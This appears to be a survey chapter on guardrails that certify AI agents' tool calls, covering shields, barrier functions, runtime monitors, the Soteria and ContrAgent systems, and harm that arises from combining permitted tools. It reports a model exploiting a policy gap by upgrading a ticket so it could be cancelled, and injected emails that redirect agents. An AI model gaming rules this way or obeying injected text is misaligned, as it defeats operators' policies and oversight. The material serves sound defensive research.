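Setwise soundness is easy to achieve by admitting nothing. How much a sound gate can admit depends on its information. Suppose that an action is viable in state $x$ but not in state $x'$, and that the two states look similar to the gate. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two states in the probability of anything the gate could observe. This is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the states look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the gate's setwise risk in $x'$, and let $\beta$ be the probability that it refuses the action in $x$, where the action would be safe and useful. Wan and colleagues prove that

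$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1.$$

In $x'$, the gate must admit the action with probability at most $\bar\alpha$. Changing the state to $x$ can raise that probability by at most $\delta$, because the gate's decision depends only on what it observes. So even in $x$, where the action is safe, the gate admits it with probability at most $\bar\alpha+\delta$. If $\delta=0.2$ and wrong admissions must stay below 1%, the gate must refuse the useful action at least 79% of the time.

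The airline's system might confirm that a ticket is unused for only 20% of unused tickets, and return "no record" for the rest and for every used ticket. A gate can admit every confirmed cancellation, but it can admit at most 1% of requests with no record, or it would cancel too many used tickets. It therefore admits $0.2+0.8\times0.01=20.8\%$ of legitimate cancellations and refuses 79.2%, which is almost exactly the theoretical minimum refusal rate.

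A better-designed gate cannot avoid this limit. Tolerating more risk helps little, since allowing 5% wrong admissions lowers the minimum refusal rate only to 75%. More readings help if some of them respond to the difference between the states, but if none do, $\delta$ stays at zero however many are taken. For sensors with a linear response and normally distributed noise, the paper's upper limit on $\delta$ grows with the square root of the number of readings, so if one reading gives a limit of 0.02, 100 readings give 0.2.

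A system can operate safely despite the ambiguity. Engineers may be able to show in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur, for example by limiting the booking agent to trips that start at least a day later. The gate can also admit actions that are safe in both states, such as putting a cancellation on hold until the flight record arrives. If no such action exists, the fallback takes over and a member of staff deals with the request. Designers who accept a limited risk instead need a different argument, because under this one every non-viable action in the set is a failure.

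Improving the sensors is another option, but they have to measure what certification depends on. Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, show that being able to tell two states apart is not enough to certify an action. For example, a drone near a wall that runs diagonally across the map might have a sensor that measures only its east-west position. The sensor can distinguish the drone's position from a point one metre closer to the wall, because the two also differ in the east-west direction. But the drone's north-south position could be anything, so its distance from the wall has no known lower limit and the gate cannot certify any approach. In a similar two-variable example in the paper, the best plan for telling two given states apart allocates every measurement to one variable, while the best plan for certifying actions allocates about 63%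 to that variable and 37% to the other.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning had this kind of setwise gate well before the theorem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a *shield* in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game against the environment. The shield permits an action only if the system can still avoid every violation afterwards, whatever moves the model allows the environment to make.

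Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Opening the valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds. The outflow may be zero, so opening the valve could add 6 litres before anything can stop it. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game for this small example has 602 states.

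The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe choices afterwards. For the second arrangement, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the learner submit a ranked list, from which the shield runs the first safe action. A longer list gives the learner no better chance of getting a bad action through, because the shield works out the whole safe set from one model. The same retrying would defeat a gate with a 5% error rate per proposal.

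The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could cause an overflow. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that learners with incomplete information may also break the specification if the shield's model has the wrong structure.

Some newer shields allow a chosen amount of risk. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blocks disallowed actions at every training step. One of its tests, in which a simulated agent had to avoid lava on slippery ground, used risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. If the threshold is above zero, engineers have to work out how much risk a selector could accumulate by always picking the most dangerous permitted action.

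### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, engineers often describe the set of safe commands with a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the method. In a simple version, with a constant $\gamma>0$, the permitted commands in state $x$ are

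$$K(x)=\{u:\ \dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)\},$$

where $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$. The system may approach the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose a drone is at distance $h$ from a wall and the command is its speed $v$ towards the wall. Then $\dot h=-v$, and the condition becomes $v\le\gamma h$. With $\gamma=1$ per second, the drone may approach at up to 3 metres per second from 3 metres away, but only half a metre per second from half a metre away, so it never reaches the wall. If a gust pushes it past the limit, $h$ becomes negative and the condition requires it to back away.

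A filter usually runs the permitted command closest to the selector's request. If the selector asks for 5 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, the drone flies at 3 metres per second. The main theorem in the survey covers any controller that chooses from $K(x)$ and whose commands do not jump as the state changes. A language model's commands may jump, so engineers would need to extend the proof to cover them. Like a shield, the filter defines a whole set of safe commands, so retrying doesn't weaken it when the model of the system is right and the state is known.

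A real drone also cannot change speed instantly, so $h$ has to account for its stopping distance. Otherwise, there may be no command that satisfies both the safety condition and the motors' limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this conflict and gives tests for linear systems that can show in advance that a permitted command will always exist.

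Measurement errors require a margin here too. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that tightening the condition by a valid error bound preserves safety. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to obtain a high-probability guarantee over a limited time from noisy measurements. Wan and colleagues warn that if the calibration data come from one controller's runs, such guarantees do not automatically carry over to other selectors.

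Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a barrier-based filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The filter gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, until the backup has full control at the edge of the safe region. In 14 tests, a human pilot acted as a hostile selector and tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

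The limit on g-forces held less exactly. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. Their model included a delay but did not allow the force to overshoot the command, so the filter admitted commands that were safe in the model but took the aircraft slightly over the limit.

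### Several gates at once

The theorem assumes a single gate between the selector and the world. Wan and colleagues say that several gates on separate channels, each with its own information, would require a new risk calculation.

Suppose two drones reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, each with its own gate and no way to communicate. Either drone can safely go through alone, but if both gates permit "go", the drones may collide. Each gate therefore needs its own list of permitted actions, chosen so that any action on one list is safe with any action on the other. Here that means making one particular drone wait, even when the other isn't going to move.

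Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build such lists automatically. They tested the lists with agents that moved at random on a small grid and had to reach their targets without colliding. The table gives the results for two agents on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, using the less restrictive of their two shields.

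| Setup | Collisions | Shield found no safe action | Both reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| Shield, agents see cells within a radius of 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Shield, agents see cells within a radius of 1 | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Shield, agents see no neighbouring cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

The shields prevented every collision, but with too little information they often could not guarantee that any action was safe. With three agents and a radius of 1, this happened in 41.4% of runs. A real system would then need a fallback that works without communication, and stopping may not be enough if another agent is about to move into the same cell.

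### Computing the set of safe actions

Wan and colleagues also take the viable set as given, and computing it is often the hardest part. A common exact method solves an equation over all possible states. The F-16 model used by Singletary and colleagues has eight state variables, so a grid with 100 values for each would have $10^{16}$ points. Singletary and colleagues instead simulate the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and check that the aircraft stays within the limits. This scales much better, but Hobbs and colleagues note that long simulations become more sensitive to noise, and that checking a finite number of moments doesn't strictly prove that the path between them is safe.

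Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that no algorithm can decide whether an unsafe state is reachable in sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with abrupt changes of mode. Verifiers therefore compute a set that includes every state the system could reach and possibly some that it could not. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe states. When the set does contain an unsafe state, the system may not actually be able to reach it, so a gate built this way has to refuse some safe actions.

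The booking agent's engineers must derive the set of safe calls from written rules and database records, because the agent has no equations of motion to approximate. Either source may be incomplete.

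## Checking calls at the boundary: verified code and agent tools

Programmers faced a similar problem before language models could call tools. They often link a program they have proved correct to unverified libraries. The proof relies on assumptions about those libraries, but compilers usually discard the assumptions when they produce the runnable program. A faulty or malicious library can then violate the assumptions without anyone noticing.

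*Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) presents SCIO\*, a system that turns such assumptions into checks that run alongside the program. IO stands for input and output, such as reading files or sending data over a network. SCIO\* works for F\*, a programming language in which people can prove properties of their code and have a computer check the proofs.

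### A verified web server and an unverified handler

The main example is a simple web server. The verified part accepts connections, reads each request, checks that it is valid HTTP and passes it to an unverified handler, which decides how to reply and may be malicious. Andrici and colleagues proved that the server responds to every request, under certain assumptions about the handler.

Each input or output operation in this system adds an event to a trace, and a contract's conditions can mention any earlier event. For example, the server gives the handler a "send" function for replying to the client. The precondition of "send" is that the reply is valid HTTP and that the current request has not yet had a reply. The handler's postcondition is that it either wrote to the client or returned an error. It must also have opened files only in one permitted folder, and read and closed only files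 it opened itself.

SCIO* runs a check whenever the handler calls into the server or returns to it. The simplest malicious handler reports success immediately without replying. When the handler returns, the check finds no reply in the trace and changes the success to an error. The server sends the client a standard error message after any handler error, so the request still gets a response. Another malicious handler calls "send" with the text "hello", which is not a valid HTTP response. The check rejects this call before anything reaches the client.

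The server's calls to the handler need no checks, because the server's proof shows that the server passes on only valid requests. A proof therefore supports the assume-guarantee rule's premise about the server, while runtime checks support its premise about the handler.

### When a check on return comes too late

Suppose the handler opens a password file and sends its contents to an attacker. A check run when the handler returns would find both events in the trace, but the attacker would already have the passwords. The server can make up for a missing reply by sending an error message, but it can't take back a leaked password.

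SCIO* therefore also uses a *reference monitor*, which checks every input or output operation against an access policy before carrying it out. The handler receives a library for these operations, and if the policy forbids one, the library returns an error instead of performing it. The programming language ensures that the handler can't bypass this check, because the handler must be written as a function that takes the library as an argument and has no other way to access files or the network.

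The trace also records whether the server or the handler caused each event, so the policy can forbid the handler from writing to the network directly while still allowing the server to write when the handler calls "send".

A complete trace would grow without limit, so programmers can have the monitor store a summary instead. The web server's summary lists the files the handler has opened and the connections that have received data, and records whether the current request has received a reply. F* requires a proof that each check on the summary gives a safe answer for every trace the summary could represent. Some assumptions have no check that is both precise and fast enough, so designers have to rely on different assumptions.

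### Which side is in control

What the system guarantees depends on whether the verified or the unverified code starts the run. Let $P$ be the verified program, $C$ the unverified code, and $\mathrm{beh}(C[P])$ the set of complete runs that the two can produce together. If $P$ starts the run and uses $C$ as a library, Andrici and colleagues prove that, for every $C$,

$$\mathrm{beh}(C[P]) \subseteq \psi,$$

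where $\psi$ is the postcondition of $P$. The web server therefore responds to every request, whatever handler it uses. The framework covers only code that always terminates, however. A handler in an ordinary programming language could run forever, and the client would never get a response.

If $C$ starts the run and uses $P$ as a library, the theorem guarantees less:

$$\mathrm{beh}(C[P]) \subseteq \Sigma.$$

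Here $\Sigma$ describes only what the access policy allows. Each function in $P$ still meets its own contract when $C$ calls it, but $C$ may call the functions in an unhelpful order or not at all. In one example, the verified library writes log entries, and the policy lets the untrusted program perform an operation only immediately after logging it. The theorem guarantees that no operation goes unlogged, but it does not guarantee that the program does anything useful.

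The booking agent follows this second arrangement, because the language model is in control and calls the verified tools as a library. Any guarantee about the agent's whole run must therefore come from what the gate enforces.

The 2023 proofs assume that the unverified code is also written in a restricted form of F*, and they do not cover the translation into OCaml, the language the server runs in. In tests of the translated server, the checks still blocked several attacks by malicious handlers.

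*SecRef* (Andrici and Hriţcu, 2025) later filled some of these gaps for verified code that shares part of its memory with unverified code. The system tracks which parts the verified code may share, guarantees that a call to unverified code leaves the rest of its memory unchanged, and checks the remaining assumptions at runtime. Andrici and Hriţcu used it to build a verified scheduler that runs unverified threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor.

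*Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova et al., 2026) translates verified F* programs into a small separate language and proves that the result keeps its guarantees when linked to any unverified code in that language. Its example is a wrapper around an AI agent that edits a file. The wrapper reads the file, lets the agent work, reads the file again and runs a validation function on the old and new contents. If the wrapper reports success, the new contents passed validation, however the agent behaved. Checking after the agent returns is enough because the guarantee covers only what the wrapper reports. The wrapper does not restore the file if validation fails, and it does not check other files that the agent may have changed.

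### Plans that a program can check

A gate can block a language model's forbidden tool call, but the model may then have no acceptable way to finish its task. Soteria, the system that He and colleagues tested on the airline tasks, addresses this by checking a plan before any tool runs. The model writes the plan in a small programming language, and a verifier either accepts it or reports what is wrong.

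The rules are logical formulas over the trace. The rule about flown trips, for instance, is

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{NotFlown}:\quad c' \prec c,\quad c'.\text{id}=c.\text{id},\quad c'.\text{result}=\text{true}.$$

It requires every cancellation $c$ to come after a check $c'$ confirming that the customer had not flown any part of the same reservation.

A plan is a *guarded transition system*, which is essentially a flowchart. Transitions lead from one stage to another, and each makes at most one tool call. A transition can have a *guard*, a condition that the data collected so far must meet before the plan can take that transition. The plan ends in a stage that marks the task as either complete or impossible to complete safely.

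In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and a simplified policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking. The language model produces this faulty plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse the request.
4. Cancel the reservation.

The verifier works out the condition $K(s)$ that must be true at each stage $s$, given the guards on the way there and the guarantees of the tools already called. It then turns the requirements on the plan into logical statements and passes them to Dafny, an automated program verifier.

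Some of these statements concern tool contracts. If the plan calls a tool with precondition $P$ from stage $s$ under guard $g$, Dafny must prove that

$$K(s) \wedge g \;\Rightarrow\; P.$$

Others ensure that the plan cannot get stuck. Every stage must be reachable, and at least one of the guards $g_1,\dots,g_n$ on the way out must hold:

$$K(s) \;\Rightarrow\; g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n.$$

The faulty plan passes this test at step 3, because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.

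To check the rules over the trace, the verifier adds records to the plan. These records exist only for the proof. They number the steps, list the calls to each tool that a rule mentions, and track which tool results contributed to each value. Dafny must prove that every rule holds at the end of every path through the plan. A cancellation without an earlier check would still be visible at the end, because the list of calls only grows.

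On the path that cancels the reservation, the faulty plan's records contain one cancellation and no check for flown trips. The rule requires a matching check, so the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the language model, which can then revise the plan, up to eight times in the main experiments. A corrected version checks for flown trips after step 1 and continues only if there are none.

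Plans cannot contain loops, but they can call the language model for a judgement, such as which flights to choose, and attach a condition to the answer, such as that the flights must have enough seats. The proof assumes that the condition holds, and the system checks it at runtime. If the model's answers keep failing the check, the run stops.

### Reusing verified sub-plans

Airline policies contain standard procedures, such as cancelling a trip or issuing a refund. Soteria stores a verified *sub-plan* for each procedure, with a contract like a tool's. A larger plan can call a sub-plan if the sub-plan's precondition holds, and the proof of the larger plan then relies on the sub-plan's postcondition without examining its steps. The ordinary rules for combining contracts apply because Soteria has also verified the larger plan.

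He and colleagues tested sub-plans on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. With sub-plans, 65 of the 68 required plans passed verification within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them. About half passed on the first attempt with sub-plans, compared with about a quarter without. The remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which are easier to fix than missing steps.

When a rule connects a call inside one sub-plan with a call inside another, the verifier can check it in advance only if the contracts mention those calls, but the runtime monitor observes both calls even if the contracts omit them.

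### Why the monitor still checks every call

A correct plan does not guarantee a correct run, because the language model carrying it out may deviate from it. Soteria has two modes to handle this. In strict mode, the model can make only the calls that the verified plan allows next. In guided mode, the model receives the remaining steps but can make other calls, and a monitor checks each one against the contracts and rules.

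Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode refuses the look-up, although it is harmless. Guided mode allows it because it breaks no rule.

Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and tests the rules on the result. If the model tries to cancel without checking for flown trips, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The model can then make the check and try again, and the cancellation goes through if the trip is unflown. This is fast because the monitor tests the rules on one trace instead of proving them for all possible traces. If a rule depends on a call's result, the monitor can finish checking the rule only after the call, which may be too late if the call changed something.

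The monitor cannot force the model to take a required step. For example, one benchmark requires agents to read back every file they write. Soteria checks in advance that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and checks when the task ends that the agent took it. A model that leaves the plan can still stop without reading the file, but the final check then reports the missing step.

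### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested four language models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs such as managing files and editing documents. They compared Soteria with four alternatives. One had no guardrail, one used a language model to judge each call, and two used rule-based monitors without verified plans.

*Conformance* is the share of tasks the agent attempts without breaking a rule, whether or not it completes them. Soteria reached 100% conformance for every model on every benchmark, while no alternative exceeded 93%. *Success* also requires the agent to complete the task. The table compares Soteria's success rate with that of the best alternative in each case.

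| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Part of this gain comes from the definition of success, because a completed task counts as a failure if the agent broke a rule. If rule-breaking is ignored, Opus completed 53.5% of the retail tasks without a guardrail, so its rise to 90.4% reflects more completed tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed 60% of the airline tasks both with Soteria and with one of the rule-based monitors, so its whole gain there came from breaking fewer rules. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail but only 18.6% with Soteria.

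The plans seem to have helped Opus mainly by getting it to act. Without a guardrail, it made the expected change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one. In one retail task, it made 11 calls to gather the information for an exchange and then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan, it finished the same exchange in 11 calls.

Without the monitor, verifying plans prevented few violations. For Gemini on the airline tasks, verification reduced violations from 27 to 24, adding sub-plans reduced them to 22, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero.

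The results in the table come from one attempt per task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48% for the best alternative, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Conformance was still 100% in every run. Soteria also costs more in conversations, because the model writes a new plan after each customer message. With Opus, an airline task cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without a guardrail.

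### Verdicts on unfinished traces

Soteria checks some rules before a call and others when the task ends. ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, gives a more detailed verdict on each rule during the run. The four possible verdicts depend on whether the trace would satisfy the rule if the run ended now and whether later calls could change that.

| Verdict | If the run ended now | Could later calls change this? | Example |
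|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Satisfied | No | "No refund before approval", once approval has been given |
| Currently satisfied | Satisfied | Yes | The same rule, before any approval or refund |
| Currently violated | Violated | Yes | "Every refund is followed by a confirmation", just after a refund |
| Permanently violated | Violated | No | "No refund before approval", after an unapproved refund |

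A monitor with only two verdicts would have to treat the missing confirmation either as a violation, and perhaps block the refund, or as no problem. ContrAgent blocks a call only if it would cause a permanent violation. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any unfinished obligations, and those that remain unfinished count as failures.

Each contract also includes an assumption about the agent's environment, such as that a policy service supplies valid authorization limits. If the assumption is permanently violated, the agent is no longer responsible for meeting the contract's guarantee. This lets engineers distinguish a badly behaved agent from a faulty service. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but this does not undo whatever the tool did to produce it.

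A stricter rule can require the confirmation to be the agent's next action after a refund. ContrAgent can enforce this more firmly by refusing every other call, although the agent may still end the session. Such rules can also conflict. If one rule requires a confirmation immediately after a refund and another requires an update to the accounts immediately after a refund, the agent cannot satisfy both once it issues a refund. ContrAgent checks in advance whether all its contracts can hold together, but these two pass because a session without refunds satisfies both. Soteria's verifier would reject any plan containing a refund under these rules, because it examines the whole path before the first call.

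Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. Without enforcement, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of permitted tasks but avoided the forbidden action in only 32% of forbidden tasks. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the procedures in the prompt gave 64% and 94%, and using a second language model as a judge gave 24% and 98%.

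With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks handled safely fell to 45% when the procedures were only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The share of permitted tasks completed with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%.

### What conformance leaves open

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that goes further than a rule-based monitor by requiring the agent to supply a proof with every call. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family. The family and the agency agree that the agent will spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A gate called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove for each call, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

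Let $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies the agreement, and let $v$ be the part of the state that the agent can see. A model $D(i,s,s')$ lists every state $s'$ that might occur during a call with input $i$ from state $s$. The agent must prove that

$$\forall s:\; \big(\mathrm{View}(s)=v \,\wedge\, C(s)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall s':\; \big(D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big).$$

In words, every state that the call might lead to must satisfy the agreement, regardless of what the agent cannot see. The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one resulting state. Otherwise it could get a call accepted because the model did not cover it. The full version also allows for changes to the state while the agent prepares its proof.

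As with Sha's sorting program, the untrusted side does the difficult work and the trusted side only checks it. The agent can divide the budget between bookings in any way it can justify, and nobody has to write a separate limit for each payment. In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent has no valid proof. It requests a rating from an AI model that both parties chose and gets a 5. Repeating the request returns the same recorded rating. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock refuses that call too, without needing to recognize the email as an attack.

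Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreement holds at every moment of the run, whatever the agent does. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound and that the Airlock runs as specified. The Airlock must also bring the agreement into force only in a state that satisfies it, and its own actions must not break the agreement afterwards. The theorem further assumes that the tool models include everything the tools can do. If a booking service adds a fee that its model leaves out, a correct proof could allow the agent to exceed the budget.

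Even with accurate tool models, the theorem covers only the recorded state, that is, what the tools would report. Different situations in the world can produce the same record. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that text returned by a service may be false, a hotel reported as available is not yet reserved, and a search that times out does not prove that no matching record exists. The hotel with a rating of 8 may be unsuitable for the family, but the agreement counts the chosen model's verdict as true.

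The booking agent has the same weakness. Suppose a customer flew the first part of a trip this morning, but the airline has not yet updated its records. The agent checks for flown trips, the tool reports none, and the agent cancels a partly used ticket, even though the trace satisfies the rule and the monitor worked correctly. Ruling this out requires showing that the records are up to date whenever the agent relies on them, which neither the monitor nor a proof about the plan can show.

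People also have to decide what the rules should be. He and colleagues needed a few hours per benchmark to prepare their 98 rules. Xiao and colleagues have a language model draft the contracts, then translate each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. A reviewer may notice an incorrect formula, but a missing rule is harder to notice.

Missing rules can matter more than errors in the monitor. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench traces, and their contracts detected 75.1% of them. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in what the contracts cover. Monitoring tool calls also misses harm that doesn't involve one. In replays of attacks that hid instructions in emails and other data, 82% of those ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call.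 Some only changed what the agent told the user.

A conformance score also depends on which rules it includes. On recorded airline, retail and telecom tasks, Claude 3.7 did not complete any task in all four attempts without breaking any of the rules that Xiao and colleagues had formalized. In nearly all of its otherwise successful runs, it broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule left out of the score, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks in all four attempts with no violations, depending on the domain.

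An airline run recorded by He and colleagues shows how an agent can exploit a gap in the rules. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation that was not eligible for cancellation. GPT-5.4-mini, without a guardrail, upgraded it to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full credit, although the policy does not permit this workaround. The agent also skipped the check for flown trips, so Soteria's monitor would have stopped the cancellation. But neither of Soteria's two cancellation rules forbids the upgrade. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and confirmed that the customer had not flown would satisfy both. To close the gap, somebody would have to notice the workaround and add a rule, for example that only the cabin class at the time of the customer's request counts.

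## Harm from combinations of permitted tools

Upgrading a reservation and then cancelling it reaches a forbidden result through calls that the rules allow individually. Private data can leak in the same way. Suppose an office agent has verified tools for reading files, summarizing text and sending email. A manager asks it to compare the company's salaries with public industry figures and send the result to a mailing list. The manager is allowed to read the salary file, and the agent is allowed to summarize anything it reads and to email the list. Every call satisfies its tool's contract, but people who aren't allowed to see the salaries now have them.

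*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example and calls the problem *permission laundering*. It can happen without an attacker, when an agent is trying to be helpful. A rule over the trace, like those Soteria enforces, could forbid sending email after reading the salary file. But somebody has to think of each dangerous combination first, and a library of only 32 tools contains 4,960 sets of three.

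### Calculating what tools can do together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a method for working out what a set of tools makes possible. The model consists of capabilities, such as "read the salary file", and rules of the form $(S,T)$, which mean that a system with every capability in $S$ also gains every capability in $T$. Together they form a directed hypergraph, in which one arrow can require several capabilities at once, unlike in an ordinary directed graph.

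To find everything that a starting set $A$ leads to, set $C_0=A$ and repeatedly apply all the rules whose requirements are met:

$$C_{i+1}=C_i\cup\bigcup\{T : (S,T)\text{ is a rule and }S\subseteq C_i\}.$$

The process stops when a round adds nothing new, and the result is the *closure* of $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$. In one of Spera's examples, a travel agent starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and reading the customer's profile. Eight rules then give it all 12 capabilities in the example within five rounds, including offering a discounted package, which requires a flight, a hotel and insurance. The calculation is fast because its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule list.

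The leak needs only three capabilities. Let $r$ be reading the salary file, $m$ sending email to the list, and $f$ the forbidden result, a leak. The only rule is $(\{r,m\},\{f\})$, so

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{r\})=\{r\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{m\})=\{m\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{r,m\})=\{r,m,f\}.$$

The summarizer does not appear, because the agent could leak the file without it. Summarizing the file does make the leak harder to catch, since a filter that looks for copied text would miss a summary.

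Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The main theorem is that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one, which the three-capability example proves by itself. This cannot happen if every rule has a single requirement, because anything the combined set produces would then follow from one of the two sets alone. A diagram that shows only which tool leads to which therefore cannot represent the leak, unless it includes an artificial node for "has both".

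Adding a capability never removes anything from the closure, so every subset of a safe set is safe. Engineers can therefore identify every unsafe set by listing only the *minimal unsafe sets*, such as $\{r,m\}$ here, which become safe if any one member is removed. With a complete list, they could check a new group of agents by testing whether the agents' combined tools contain all the members of any listed set.

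However, the list can be far too long to write down. If a harm needs 20 ingredients and two different tools can supply each one, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, minimal unsafe sets of tools. Finding the smallest unsafe set is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Spera makes a stronger claim, that even deciding whether one given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, and so probably infeasible for large sets. This cannot be right unless P = NP, because an engineer can compute the set's closure, then recompute it with each member left out, which takes 21 fast calculations for a set of 20. Another theorem in the paper implies that each extra capability adds no more than it would have added earlier. The three-capability example contradicts this, because the first tool adds one capability and the second adds two. Neither mistake affects the main theorem.

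### Safe alone and safe in every state

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. The closure is equivalent to a 1976 method for drawing conclusions from if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. The paper's contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents and conclude that checking components individually can never guarantee the safety of the whole, however carefully engineers design them.

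That conclusion is too broad, because it depends on what the check covers. In Spera's model, a component passes if it cannot reach the forbidden result by itself. The shared-invariant theorem also covers what a component could do from states that other components created.

For the office agent, the invariant could be that no salary data has reached the list and that a trusted flag is on whenever the session has read the salary file. The ordinary email tool can break this invariant, because the selector can call it after reading the file. An email tool that blocks messages to the list while the flag is on preserves the invariant, and so does a file reader that always sets the flag. No sequence of calls to these two tools can then leak the file. Engineers can still verify each tool separately if they account for what the other tools may already have done.

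In Spera's model, an agent keeps every capability it gains, so the model cannot represent the loss of a permission. The closure of "read the salary file" and "email the list" contains the leak even if a gate disables email as soon as the agent opens the file. The calculation is therefore a good warning about an unrestricted selector, but it can wrongly classify a system as unsafe when its gate withdraws permissions in time.

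### How often combinations cause harm

Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tasks that use several tools. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed two or more capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other. An automatic rule identified these dependencies. Spera notes that the rule may have counted too many or too few, although hand-labelling a tenth of the runs gave it some support.

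The 42.6% figure shows that many real tasks contain joint dependencies, which diagrams of single arrows leave out. It does not mean that this share of tasks is dangerous, because a joint dependency can be harmless, as when someone needs both flight and hotel prices before choosing a package.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of harm. It reviews attack studies in which combinations of tools caused far more of the confirmed vulnerabilities than single tools did.

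*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues) tested 14 business requests about finance, security and personnel. A language model divided each request into three subtasks, and the two safety filters that counted towards the result passed all 42 subtasks. But two other language models, which assessed each plan as a whole, judged that 10 of the 14 broke company policy. One plan extracted customer records, reformatted them and published them to an outside dashboard without the required approval.

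The sample is small, and a language model wrote the requests to produce violations, so the 71% figure can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary office work. Even for a random sample of this kind of request, 10 out of 14 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 88%. In one of the 10 cases, the violation was also visible in a single subtask. Two further filters flagged many of the subtasks or plans, but they also flagged harmless ones, so they were of little use for telling harmful from harmless.

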